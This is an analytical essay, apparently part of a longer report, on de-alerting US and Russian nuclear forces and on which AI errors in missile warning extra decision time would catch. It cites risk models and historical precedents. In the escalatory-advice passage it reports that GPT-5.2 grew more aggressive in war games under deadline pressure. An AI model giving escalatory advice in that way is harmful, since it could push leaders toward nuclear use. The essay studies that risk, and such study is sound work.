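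In 2015 a group of American and Russian generals argued that giving up launch on warning would not destabilise deterrence, because both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike and retaliate (Common Dreams, 2015). According to the report, there would also be no race to put missiles back on alert, since they would never have come off it.

If only the policy changed, the missiles would still be ready, and crews could launch them twenty minutes early using the targets and orders planned for retaliation after a detonation. A president who was convinced that an attack was real might tell them to. Deleting launch on warning from the plan would probably restrain a president more than a public declaration would, because the officer giving the one-minute briefing would no longer have a prepared option to offer. The president alone could still overrule that restraint.

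### Switches in the silos

The simplest physical step uses a switch that every American silo already has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) explains that when maintenance workers enter a silo, they first turn a key in a box in the equipment room and pull out a locking pin. This opens a circuit, so a launch command can no longer ignite the missile's first-stage motor. The launch crew, in a bunker several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. "Safing" the whole force would mean doing this in every silo and leaving the circuits open.

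Two maintenance workers and two guards would have to visit each silo to reverse it. In a passage quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Blair assumed two teams for each group of ten silos. He allowed an hour for preparation and travel, an hour and a half at each silo (including an hour waiting for a security plug in the hatch to open) and about nine minutes to drive to the next one. For 450 missiles in 45 groups, his figures give the following schedule.

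| Hours after the order | Missiles back on alert |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 90 |
| 4.2 | 180 |
| 5.8 | 270 |
| 7.5 | 360 |
| 9.1 | 450 |

With only one team for each group, the last missile would be ready after about 17 hours. In 1994, however, STRATCOM said that changing the alert status of the 580 missiles it then had would take about four days. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it would take less time, because in 1991 crews safed 450 missiles in two days at most. The 1991 operation is good evidence of how fast crews can visit the silos, but re-alerting also requires testing each missile's weapon and security systems.

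On any of these estimates, the switches would prevent a launch on warning from the silos, because the first missiles would take two and a half hours to return to alert and a warhead from Russia arrives in about half an hour. This protection lasts only while the switches stay off. Early in a crisis, a government could send out the teams and have every silo missile back on alert the next morning, before any false alarm occurred. The switches would have worked well in the quiet periods of 1979 and 1980, but in a crisis, when leaders would be more willing to believe a warning, a government might already have turned them back on.

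For this reason, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) combines the switches with the change in policy. If the war plan contained no rapid-launch option, the military would have little reason to re-alert the missiles in a crisis. In separate recommendations, the organization asks the Pentagon for a new process for assessing warnings and deciding whether to launch that could take longer than the thirty-minute flight of a Russian missile.

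Satellites cannot detect some de-alerting measures, such as the turning of a key underground. In 1997 Blair and colleagues expected inspectors to check most such measures during the random visits allowed by the START I arms treaty. Those visits are no longer available. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), the two governments had prepared no binding agreement to replace it. Blair and colleagues also suggested electronic seals that would send an alert by encrypted satellite link if anyone reinstalled a removed part, but these would also need a new agreement.

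### Lids, batteries and nose cones

In the 1990s American officials wanted Russia to take warheads off its missiles, but Russian experts said they had nowhere to store so many. Blair and colleagues describe other ways of disabling a missile that those experts considered. Technicians could remove the device that generates the high-pressure gas used to open a silo's lid, so that a crew would need a large crane to open it. They could take out the battery that powers the guidance system in flight. Or they could replace the pointed nose cone with a flat cover that shelters the warheads but prevents the missile from flying.

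*From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, an article from the same year, proposes placing heavy objects on the silo lids of both countries and removing the explosive charges that blow the lids off before a launch. It also suggests that the United States remove the guidance units from its ten-warhead MX missiles and store the units in the silos.

The time to reverse these steps depends mostly on where the missing part is. A crew could probably refit a guidance unit stored in the same silo within hours, whereas refitting parts from a distant depot might take days. The steps also differ in how visible they are. A satellite could photograph a heavy object on a silo lid, or the crane that came to remove it, but not a missing battery.

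Russia also has missiles on trucks, which it can fire from inside their garages because the roofs slide open. Blair and colleagues proposed altering the garages, or disabling the launch vehicles so that crews would need at least a few hours to restore them. A truck parked in a known garage is even easier to destroy than a missile in a silo, so Russian leaders have a reason to fire its missile early, though they have less reason to hurry if the truck is hidden in a forest.

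### Submarines

If the United States safed only its silo missiles, a president could still launch on warning from submarines. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that four or five American submarines were always within reach of their targets and able to fire within 15 minutes of an order. The president would be under much less pressure to use them, because the attack would not destroy them, but could still do so out of fear.

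The American navy has experience running submarines at lower readiness. In 1997 about half of the American missile submarines at sea were travelling to their stations on "modified alert". A crew needed about 18 hours to bring one to full alert, partly because it had to remove flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues wanted most submarines to stay in that condition, with at least 24 hours between an order and a launch. American crews could also remove the guidance systems from their missiles and store them on board, but Russian crews could not, because they cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

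Blair later proposed leaving off the inverters, electronic devices that technicians install on the launch tubes of Trident submarines before a patrol. Re-alerting would then take about 24 hours. Britain has gone further, and since 1998 its submarine on patrol has needed days of notice to fire instead of minutes.

Blair and colleagues also proposed keeping most American submarines out of range of Russian targets to give Russian leaders more time. In 1997 American, British and French submarines cruised about 2,000 miles from Moscow, so Russian procedure allowed less than 15 minutes in total, with a few minutes each to detect an attack, decide on a response and send out the order. If the nearest submarines were days away from firing range, a Russian president who received a warning would have to consider only missiles with longer flights. Britain and France would have to move their submarines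 too, and the Russian navy would have to move its own to give Washington more time.

De-alerting is hardest to verify for submarines at sea. Satellites can count submarines in port, but navies send them to sea mainly to hide them. Blair and colleagues concede that neither country could determine the readiness of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements.

### Warheads kept apart from their missiles

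Storing warheads separately from missiles is a much stronger barrier, because crews have to move the heavy, dangerous warheads and install them one by one. China, India and Pakistan already keep most of their warheads this way.

Blair's intermediate version keeps the warheads near the missiles but spread out. The United States would put 225 unarmed Minuteman missiles in half of its silos and their warheads in the other half, which would hold no missiles. Eleven submarines would each carry unarmed missiles in 11 tubes and warheads in 11 others. With 143 bomber warheads in storage at air bases, this comes to 489 warheads if each missile has one, close to the 500 that Blair proposed for each side. Re-alerting would take days to weeks. The warheads are spread out so that an enemy who secretly re-armed a few missiles could not destroy them all. Blair thought the United States could put this in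 place within one to three years.

The deepest version of de-alerting moves the warheads into central depots on land, and reversing it would take weeks or months. Blair is much more cautious about this step because a depot full of warheads is a tempting target, and a country that secretly kept a handful of usable weapons could threaten most of its rival's arsenal. He would require inspectors to account for every warhead and at least the five longest-established nuclear powers to take part. States would also need a strict protocol for re-alerting, and perhaps limits on conventional forces that could attack the depots. The depots should withstand a small nuclear attack, and he suggests reusing empty missile silos.

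Storing warheads farther from their missiles makes the separation easier for inspectors to confirm, but it also makes missing a violation more dangerous. Russia would gain some hours by cheating on the silo switches, whereas it might be able to disarm the United States if it hid ten armed missiles while the American warheads sat in a few depots.

### Retiring the silo missiles

Without silo missiles, the United States would lose its main reason for launching on warning. An adversary could easily confirm the change by using satellites to watch the silos being demolished, and reversing it would take years of construction.

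In 2012, a commission of Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, proposed that the United States keep 900 warheads and no land-based ICBMs (Physics Today, *Overhaul US and Russian nuclear forces, says report*, 2012). The remaining deployed weapons would need 24 to 72 hours of preparation before launch, according to Truthout. A later Global Zero plan, summarised in the Simons Foundation's *An Alternative U.S. Nuclear Posture Review*, would go further by de-alerting and then phasing out the Minuteman III and relying on five new submarines, with a reserve of 40 bombers.

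Retiring silo-based missiles does not physically prevent a launch on warning, because submarines on station could still fire within minutes. The 2012 commission's plan addressed this by also lowering the readiness of the remaining weapons. An enemy could also attack the president and the command posts, and fear of losing them would be a reason to launch quickly even if there were no silos.

The US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept nearly all ICBMs on alert but aimed to "maximize the time available to the President". Kristensen and McKinzie report that it proposed modernising command and control and perhaps developing a mobile ICBM. A moving missile is hard to destroy, so a president would have less need to fire it early, even if it stayed on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists admits that retiring the silo missiles has little political support and is unlikely to happen soon,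 so it recommends the safety switches in the meantime.

### What Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush took a large part of the American nuclear force off alert. He ordered the strategic bombers that had been ready for decades to take off within minutes to stand down immediately, and air force crews soon unloaded and stored their weapons. He also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert, and crews used switches in the silos to prevent the Minuteman IIs from launching. Blair and colleagues write that all of this took only a few days.

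Gorbachev responded a week later. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated, promised to keep his bombers at low readiness, and confined Russia's rail-mobile missiles to their bases. In the following months, both countries moved many thousands of shorter-range warheads from their armies and navies into central storage.

The two leaders did this through matching announcements, without a treaty and without agreeing on inspections first. Bush avoided negotiations, saying that talks "would only perpetuate these systems". Satellites could count bombers on the ground and submarines in port but could not see safety switches, so at first Moscow probably had to take Bush's word about the Minuteman IIs.

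American commanders had worried about taking nuclear weapons off ships. General Colin Powell, the country's most senior military officer, carried out the order to do so in 1991, but two years earlier he had warned in a letter that putting them back during a crisis could send an "exaggerated signal to observers".

The precedent shows that governments can de-alert hundreds of missiles within days when both leaders want to. But the American missiles that Bush took off alert were already due for elimination under START I, so he gave up little that the military expected to keep. Newer missiles stayed on alert in both countries, and either country could still have launched on warning the next day. The bombers are a stronger precedent because the United States kept them in service and has left them off alert since. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that crews would need a few days to load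 them with nuclear weapons.

### Putting the steps in order

The online encyclopaedia article *De-alerting* describes a scheme that sorts de-alerted weapons by how long they take to return to high alert. Stage-one weapons need 24 hours, which rules out both the policy of launching on warning and the capability to do so. Silo switches and lower submarine readiness would roughly meet this standard, although by Blair's figures crews could restore the silo missiles well within a day. Separated warheads would belong in a deeper stage. A day is about fifty times as long as a Russian ICBM's flight, so before any weapon was ready, it would be clear whether the predicted explosions had happened.

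In 1997, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted the United States to act first, as Bush had. The main American steps would be to put into storage the warheads that most threatened Russian silos, including the 500 on MX missiles and 400 high-yield warheads on submarines. Crews would also pin open the safety switches of all Minuteman IIIs. Submarines at sea would need a day to prepare to launch and would carry four warheads per missile instead of eight. Six submarines with 24 missiles each would still have 576 warheads that Russia could not find.

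Russia would then remove the warheads from 46 missiles and 15 submarines, immobilise other silo missiles due for retirement, and disable its truck-mounted launchers. It would keep between 128 and 400 warheads on two submarines at sea. The United States would do more under the plan because Russia's forces were more vulnerable. Most of the work was estimated to take a year or two.

In June 2009, American and Russian officers, officials and scholars met in Yverdon-les-Bains, Switzerland, to discuss which measures both governments might accept. Their discussions reflected the view that de-alerting faced no fundamental obstacle. They also considered how to increase decision time, a goal governments may accept more readily than de-alerting.

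Kristensen and McKinzie's 2012 plan is more gradual. In its first physical step, crews would remove the warheads from part of the US Minuteman III force and all of Russia's SS-19s, which are ageing silo missiles with several warheads each. The crews would store the warheads centrally under monitoring, so returning the missiles to alert would take days to weeks.

| On alert | United States, 2012 | After first step | Russia, 2012 | After first step |
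|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and submarines | 446 | 185 | 159 | 127 |
| Warheads | 921 | 660 | 893 | 700 |

Kristensen and McKinzie say the United States would take two thirds of its Minuteman IIIs off alert, although their totals imply 261 missiles, which is closer to three fifths of those on alert. Russia would take only 32 missiles off alert, but each carries about six warheads. This step would make the two forces more equal and give both militaries practice at monitoring each other. It would do almost nothing to prevent a launch on a false warning, since 1,360 warheads would still be on alert.

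That protection comes only at the end of the plan's five phases. The governments would first hold talks about readiness and missile defence, then exchange military observers and have their weapons laboratories work together on monitoring. In the third phase they would choose which missiles to de-alert and agree on a timetable and inspections, through presidential orders rather than a treaty. They would take the first missiles off alert in the fourth phase. The two countries would lower the readiness of all their strategic forces only in the fifth phase, when they would also write the result into a treaty.

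In *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* (2015), the Global Zero commission chaired by Cartwright called on the United States and Russia, as a first step, to drop launch on warning from their operational strategy immediately. According to Global Zero's summary, 20 per cent of both countries' nuclear forces would then come off launch-ready alert within one year and all of them within ten. Later, every nuclear-armed country would agree not to put its weapons on high alert. More than 75 former officials, commanders and security experts supported the proposal.

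*The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (Deaile and Mauroni, 2015), which defends high alert, lists the commission's physical measures as removing warheads, locking missiles so they cannot launch for 72 hours, and taking targeting data offline. Taking the data offline would be a stronger form of de-targeting than the 1994 pledge, because crews could not restore the data from their consoles within seconds.

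On this timetable, most of the missiles could still be ready to fire after the first year. For much of the decade, the protection against a false alarm would come from the promise not to launch on warning, which neither country could verify. But a president could make that promise immediately, without waiting for inspectors. With New START gone, the Union of Concerned Scientists recommends that Washington and Moscow cooperate to reduce nuclear risks outside a formal treaty, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991.

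## Which AI errors extra time would catch

Waiting for more evidence only prevents a war if that evidence would expose the error behind the warning. Estimates of the risk from false alarms mostly come down to three terms:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × share still unresolved at the deadline × chance that the leader then launches

AI could raise the risk of a mistaken launch in three ways. A more sensitive detector could produce more alarms, software whose output nobody can question could make them slower to resolve, and automation bias could make a leader readier to fire. Good software could have the opposite effects. De-alerting and ending launch on warning mainly reduce the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when decision time runs out, because they postpone or remove that deadline.

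Crews dismiss absurd alarms first, so the alarms still unresolved at the deadline tend to be convincing.

### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, compared two rules for firing before an attack lands. Both are forms of launch on warning, but she uses that name only for the looser one, which lets the president act on a report from one type of sensor. NORAD's figures show six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983, about one a year. If the president fired every time, the expected wait for an accidental war would be about a year.

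Under the stricter rule, satellites and radars must both report an attack. Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order, and calculated that two false alarms of an attack by land-based missiles would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other. At one alarm a year, the chance that the next one begins that soon is:

27 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 0.00005

The expected wait is then at least 19,467 years. But Marsh assumed that the two kinds of sensor fail independently. If one alarm in a thousand came from a shared error, the wait would fall to about 950 years.

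Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that leaders who launched on warning during a lengthy crisis would face a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack about half the time. This estimate covers only the first two terms of the formula, and only during a crisis. They did not estimate how often such crises occur, and leaders might not launch an attack even after such an alarm.

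Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and treating retaliation as automatic once time ran out. NORAD held 43 of those conferences in 1977 and 255 in 1983, but Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) made the most complete public estimate of the risk in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could end in a launch by either the United States or Russia. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing different values from those ranges each time. One version of the model allows a mistaken launch at any time, and the other only during a US-Russian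 crisis.

| Yearly probability of a launch on a false warning | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A median yearly probability of 0.9 per cent means roughly one war a century, but the top of that range is 350 times the bottom. History hardly narrows the range, since 37 years without such a war are still compatible with a yearly probability of up to 8 per cent, according to calculations by Barrett and colleagues.

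The weakest input is the last term of the formula, the chance that a leader would launch on a serious false warning. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues' supplement treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, because no such case has occurred, and so the average is 50 per cent. For calm periods they had one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, from which their method produces an average of one in three. These values represent ignorance fairly, but they are almost no evidence of what a president would do. If the true figure in a crisis were 1 per cent, the crisis risk would be about a fiftieth of what the average implies. If Podvig is right that Soviet planners meant to wait for explosions, the figure for Moscow in 1983 was close to zero.

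Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones and that false alarms still happen as often as they did between 1977 and 1983. They think their inputs probably overstate some dangers, but the model omits other routes to war.

Barrett and colleagues' median is close to the cryptographer Martin Hellman's earlier estimate that the risk of nuclear war from all causes is about 1 per cent a year. The agreement is weak support, because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from him. Hellman sees significant difficulties in applying methods from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later collected 60 historical incidents but did not calculate an overall probability (*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, 2018).

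Models like these are better at comparing safeguards than at predicting when a war will happen, although some comparisons follow directly from the assumptions. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a country at lowered alert would never launch on a false alarm, so halving the time at normal alert was bound to roughly halve the risk. The result for submarines is more informative because it depends on how long alarms take to resolve.

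### How many alarms outlast the deadline

Barrett and colleagues treat the time needed to resolve an alarm as exponentially distributed. In every minute, crews have the same chance of resolving an alarm that is still open, which gives:

share unresolved = e^(−deadline ÷ average time to resolve)

They thought the average was most likely 3.5 minutes. The table applies this average to their most likely decision times in a crisis, when they assume that either country might act on data from one type of sensor. They count from the moment that sensor has supplied enough evidence, so they get more minutes than Blair, who counts only the time after the president's briefing.

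| Country warned and apparent attack | Minutes available | Share unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 16 | 1% |
| United States, submarine missiles | 3.25 | 40% |
| Russia, submarine missiles | 0 | 100% |

Almost all the unresolved alarms involve submarines. The physicist Max Tegmark (2015) writes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that most silos lie within 2,000 kilometres of an ocean, where submarine missiles could destroy them in 7 to 13 minutes, less than the fifteen minutes assumed earlier. A few extra minutes help most when the warning is of a nearby submarine launch, which is why moving the submarines has such a large effect in the model.

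None of these models includes machine learning, and nobody has measured how often AI would produce a shared error in missile warning, so the numbers in the next example are invented. Suppose alarms take three minutes on average to resolve. Now suppose that 5 per cent of them come from a shared error that no available check can expose, while the other 95 per cent resolve as before.

| Deadline | Unresolved, no shared errors | Unresolved, 5% shared errors |
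|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 13.5% | 17.9% |
| 12 minutes | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.005% | 5.0% |

Doubling the deadline from 6 to 12 minutes removes about seven-eighths of the unresolved alarms if there are no shared errors, but less than two-thirds if there are. Beyond half an hour, extra time with the same displays resolves no more alarms. The remaining 5 per cent of all alarms stay unresolved until evidence arrives by a route the fault has not affected.

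The exponential curve probably overstates how many false alarms are resolved in the first few minutes. Barrett and colleagues say they chose it by mathematical reasoning and had little data to check it against. If alarms took three minutes on average, only about one in 2,100 would last as long as the 23 minutes Petrov needed to be certain. The alarms that come closest to causing a war may be the ones that take unusually long to resolve. In that case, going from 6 to 12 minutes would help less than the table indicates, and having hours would help more.

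### Waiting past the predicted impact

Anyone can check a missile warning against its predicted impact time. If the warheads should land at 3:30 and nothing has exploded by 3:45, the warning was almost certainly false. Marsh saw this as an accidental benefit of slow procedures, since a conference that lasts past the predicted impact will probably end by itself. A policy of retaliating only after a detonation would make that wait mandatory.

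The rule would expose even an error shared by the detection, tracking and fusion software, as long as reports of explosions do not pass through the same software. This condition matters because the false display of June 1980 included missiles that had supposedly landed. According to Hayes, a single STRATCOM instruction covers both missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. That does not prove that the two functions share software, but a new fusion system could easily join them. Directly contacting the bases and cities supposedly hit would be a cruder but more independent check.

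Detonation sensors also produce errors. *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett, 2016), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT. In October 1990 American satellites detected one over the Pacific that looked like a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took several months to establish what it was.

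An asteroid explosion is unlikely to coincide with a false missile warning and appear to confirm it. With eight asteroid explosions a year, the chance of one anywhere on Earth in a given half-hour is about one in 2,200, and it would also have to happen near a predicted target. The danger is greater if a government treats an explosion as proof of an attack even when no sensor has detected a missile. Barrett writes that Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", was supposed to check for a nuclear explosion together with a loss of contact with the leadership. A terrorist bomb near Moscow could cause both. An officer in a bunker would then have permission to fire, with very little other information to guide the decision.

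But Barrett also reports an argument in Perimeter's favour, that Russian leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would have less reason to launch on warning. Waiting for explosions is much safer if the government has decided beforehand how many would count as an attack and how it would identify the attacker.

### How a crisis changes the meaning of a warning

Applied to a single warning, Bayes' rule gives:

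chance that the attack is real ≈ (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of false alarm)

Suppose that in any given hour the chance of an attack is one in 10 million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. There would be about one false alarm every eleven years. When a warning came, the chance that the attack was real would be only about 1 per cent. A crisis would raise that chance, even if the warning system's accuracy stayed the same.

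| Chance of attack in the hour | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Leaders do not know the true chance of an attack before a warning arrives. Suppose intelligence reports have persuaded a president that this chance is one in 10,000, when it is really one in a million. When a warning comes, the president will be about 91 per cent sure it is real, but the actual chance will be 9 per cent. An AI system that overestimated an enemy's hostility could cause this mistake even if it had no connection to the missile-warning system.

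Waiting past the predicted impact time would correct an AI error that had left the president 91 per cent sure an attack was under way. If only one real attack in a thousand would produce no confirmed explosion by that time, the lack of a confirmed explosion would lower the president's confidence to about 1 per cent. A slightly better radar check could not overcome such a strong belief.

Crises can also change the procedures. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. Once intelligence pointed to war, one false sensor report would be enough to justify that confidence. In a crisis, NORAD might treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs could have disabled it. If AI helps write the intelligence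 assessment, one of the two sources may be a prediction. If AI also processes the sensor data, both sources may contain the same error.

Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply that crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis take up an average of about 14 hours a year. Yet these crises produce about half the risk in the version of their model that allows mistaken launches at any time, which makes an hour of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. By this measure, if governments reversed a de-alerting step at the start of a crisis, as they could with the silo switches, about half the risk would remain.

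### Matching errors to remedies

AI could mislead a leader in several ways, and they differ in what would expose them.

| AI error | A few more minutes | Waiting past the predicted impact | Other safeguards it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief misclassification | Usually expose it | Exposes it | Few |
| Persistent misclassification | Help if the object's path or another sensor contradicts it | Exposes it | A second sensor that works differently |
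| Shared error | Rarely help | Exposes it if reports of explosions arrive separately | Raw data and software kept apart |
| Deception | Help if the deceiver cannot keep it up | Exposes a fake attack, unless a real bomb is part of it | Secure data and contact with the supposed attacker |
| Wrong forecast of an attack | Help little | Does not apply, because nothing has been launched | Limits on how leaders use forecasts |
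| Escalatory advice | Allow some argument | Does not apply | Advisers who work without the software |

Software might briefly misclassify a flash of sunlight as a missile, then correct itself a few seconds later. Existing crews would catch most of these errors before the deadline, so extra time adds little when the apparent attack comes from a distant silo, but much more when it comes from a nearby submarine.

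The software may keep misclassifying what it detects if the Sun stays in the same place or the object really is a rocket. Extra time helps only if different evidence arrives. In a hypothetical case from Barrett, space debris destroys a Russian satellite after it reports flares near the American silos. No other satellite is in position to look, and one of the northern radars has been failing its tests. The crew has to guess whether the flares were missiles and whether someone attacked the satellite. They might still not know after ten more minutes, but they would know after half an hour if there had been no explosions.

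A harder case is a real missile with a conventional warhead. The United States has considered putting such warheads on long-range missiles, and Barrett notes that their flight could resemble a nuclear attack. Satellites and radars would correctly detect a launch, and the warhead would arrive when predicted. If Russian leaders waited, they would learn that the explosion was not nuclear, which no classifier could determine from the missile's path.

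Tegmark imagines an advanced computer that shows Russian leaders a detailed map of incoming American missiles. The leaders might trust the map without knowing how the computer produced it. If a human analyst had drawn it, they could ask for the reasoning and challenge the data. With hours available, engineers could look for a fault by running the raw data through a separate program, or by restarting the system and comparing the results. That requires the government to have kept the raw data and the separate program. Otherwise, leaders would learn that the map was wrong only when the expected explosions did not happen.

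Marsh's figure of 19,467 years applies to random faults, but an adversary could deceive the system by making two sensors fail together. Barrett and colleagues similarly assume that terrorists would not deliberately time an attack to coincide with a crisis. Under that assumption, ordinary false alarms in their model are at least ten times as likely as nuclear terrorism to produce a warning that reaches a leader.

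Someone trying to start a war between two other countries could keep false missile tracks going for an extra ten minutes, but faking nuclear explosions at the predicted targets would be far harder. A forged video of a president declaring war gives no time of impact to wait for, but a government with several hours could ask the other side about the video and compare it with what that side's forces are doing. Waiting cannot help against an enemy who manipulates the software so that it hides a real attack, and the defence against that is a force that can survive the attack.

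When software wrongly predicts an attack before any launch, the prediction is much harder to disprove than a false report of incoming missiles, because an attack that doesn't come today could still come tomorrow.

*Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes a Soviet precedent for using computers to predict an attack. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union assigned some 300 operatives to watch 292 signs of a coming Western attack, including the location of nuclear warheads and any attempt to remove America's founding documents from display. Staff fed the results into a primitive computer that was meant to calculate whether Moscow should strike first. Rautenbach also describes a more recent programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed to predict the movements and goals of enemy forces five hours ahead.

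Specialists disagree about whether anyone would start a nuclear war because of such a forecast. Participants in workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found it hard to believe, and expected a government to wait for something tangible, such as a report from its early-warning system. Rautenbach is less confident that a government would wait, because leaders in a crisis may be impatient and may come to trust machines more than they do now. He adds that a government that waits for a launch loses the advantage it wanted from the forecast.

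The workshop participants are probably right that no leader would attack because of software alone. But a forecast could do great harm without being the only evidence. It could move a president down the table of probabilities above, or supply one of the two sources NORAD would need in a crisis. If the president still waited for explosions before launching, a false missile warning would not trigger a launch. But if the forecast persuaded the president to strike first, a promise not to launch on warning would be irrelevant, because the strike would not be a response to a missile warning.

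Physical de-alerting offers somewhat more protection than a promise not to launch on warning. A country whose warheads are in storage needs days or weeks to prepare a first strike with them, and in that time the predicted attack may not come. But submarines left on alert could still fire within minutes, and preparations for a strike could frighten the other side into preparing its own.

**Escalatory advice.** In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 became more aggressive under deadlines that came from the war itself. Similar deadlines would exist even if no missile could launch within a day. An army that is losing a battle may have only hours to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and ending launch on warning would not give it more time.

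AI advice could also start a nuclear war without mentioning nuclear weapons. In another of Barrett's scenarios, NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts during a conventional war over Ukraine. The planners see an ordinary air campaign, but Russian leaders think NATO is trying to take away their shorter-range nuclear weapons, and they respond with nuclear weapons. Barrett writes that standard Western doctrine calls for attacks on air defences and command posts. Software trained on that doctrine might well recommend the same targets. Longer deliberation would help only if someone taking part understood how Russian leaders would see the attack.

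Forecasts and advice also lack the feedback that makes missile warnings checkable. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop thought AI was riskiest where the stakes are high, reliable data are scarce and people cannot easily check the output. They singled out software that predicts an adversary's behaviour. Extra time does help against these errors, but a government would have to decide how to use it rather than just wait, as it could with a false missile warning.

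### Would leaders with more time want less AI?

Short deadlines create some of the pressure to put AI into nuclear systems. Participants in the Federation's workshop discussed more decision time for the president as one of the main benefits AI might bring. They also observed that governments can gain that time in other ways, and that the United States had no known method for comparing AI with a change of doctrine. If leaders stopped planning to launch on warning, they might not need software that saves two minutes.

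Another invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose an AI system cuts the average time to resolve an alarm from 3 minutes to 1.5 but raises the proportion of shared errors from 5 to 10 per cent.

| Deadline | Unresolved without the AI | Unresolved with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| 12 minutes | 6.7% | 10.0% |

With these numbers, the AI reduces the risk if the deadline is shorter than about 8.7 minutes and increases it if the deadline is longer. A government that expects to keep a six-minute deadline therefore has a sensible reason to buy the system, but would be better off without the system if it moved the deadline to twelve minutes. An AI that added no shared errors would help at either deadline, though the benefit would shrink as the deadline grew.

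Some workshop participants feared that faster AI analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. Pugwash likewise lists uses of AI that shorten the time for nuclear decisions among those that most need control. If either is right, each side could adopt faster software because the other had done so, and both would end up with shorter deadlines.

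A longer deadline would remove only some of the demand for AI. Bomber crews need early warning to take off before an attack lands, and missile-defence crews have to choose targets within minutes, whatever the policy on silo missiles. The Space Force would still have to sort through thousands of possible missile events each month. Rautenbach lists other reasons to adopt AI, including old equipment, tired analysts, hypersonic weapons that appear late on radar, and fear of falling behind a rival. A president with a whole day to decide might also ask a chatbot for more analysis.

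Officials who believe that AI has made warnings nearly free of error may see less reason to give up launch on warning. But in Barrett and colleagues' model, fewer false alarms do not reduce the risk in proportion, partly for the statistical reason that fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers handle them safely. There is also a practical concern, because crews who seldom see a false alarm get little practice at recognising one.

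No one has tested whether longer deadlines reduce the demand for AI, since neither Washington nor Moscow has given up launch on warning. The argument that they would is most convincing for software that makes the final assessment of a warning or recommends a response, where speed is the main attraction. It is weakest for software that detects and tracks missiles, which the United States already uses and would want under any policy. A longer deadline could also change how a government uses the AI it keeps. Speakers at the Federation's workshop were less worried about AI whose output people can check without time pressure, and people could check more of a warning system's output that way if nobody had to act on it within ten minutes.

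## Whether de-alerting would weaken deterrence or stability

Barack Obama campaigned for president on a promise to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert. In 2010 his administration considered lower alert rates in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, but decided against them. Its stated reason, quoted in Ford (2010), *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, was that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished returning its weapons to alert.

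Later administrations reached the same decision. The U.S. Defense Department's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* argued that forces ready for prompt launch give the president more time and more options, and leave an enemy with no confidence in a surprise first strike. It also argued that de-alerting the silo missiles would force the country to "rush to re-alert" in a crisis. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept the missiles on alert, but it conceded a good deal to supporters of de-alerting by stating that the United States does not rely on launching under attack for a credible response, because its forces can withstand an initial strike.

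No newer Nuclear Posture Review exists. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that he planned no formal review because the 2018 policy was very good. He was talking mainly about when the United States might use nuclear weapons, not about alert levels, but he didn't suggest that either would change.

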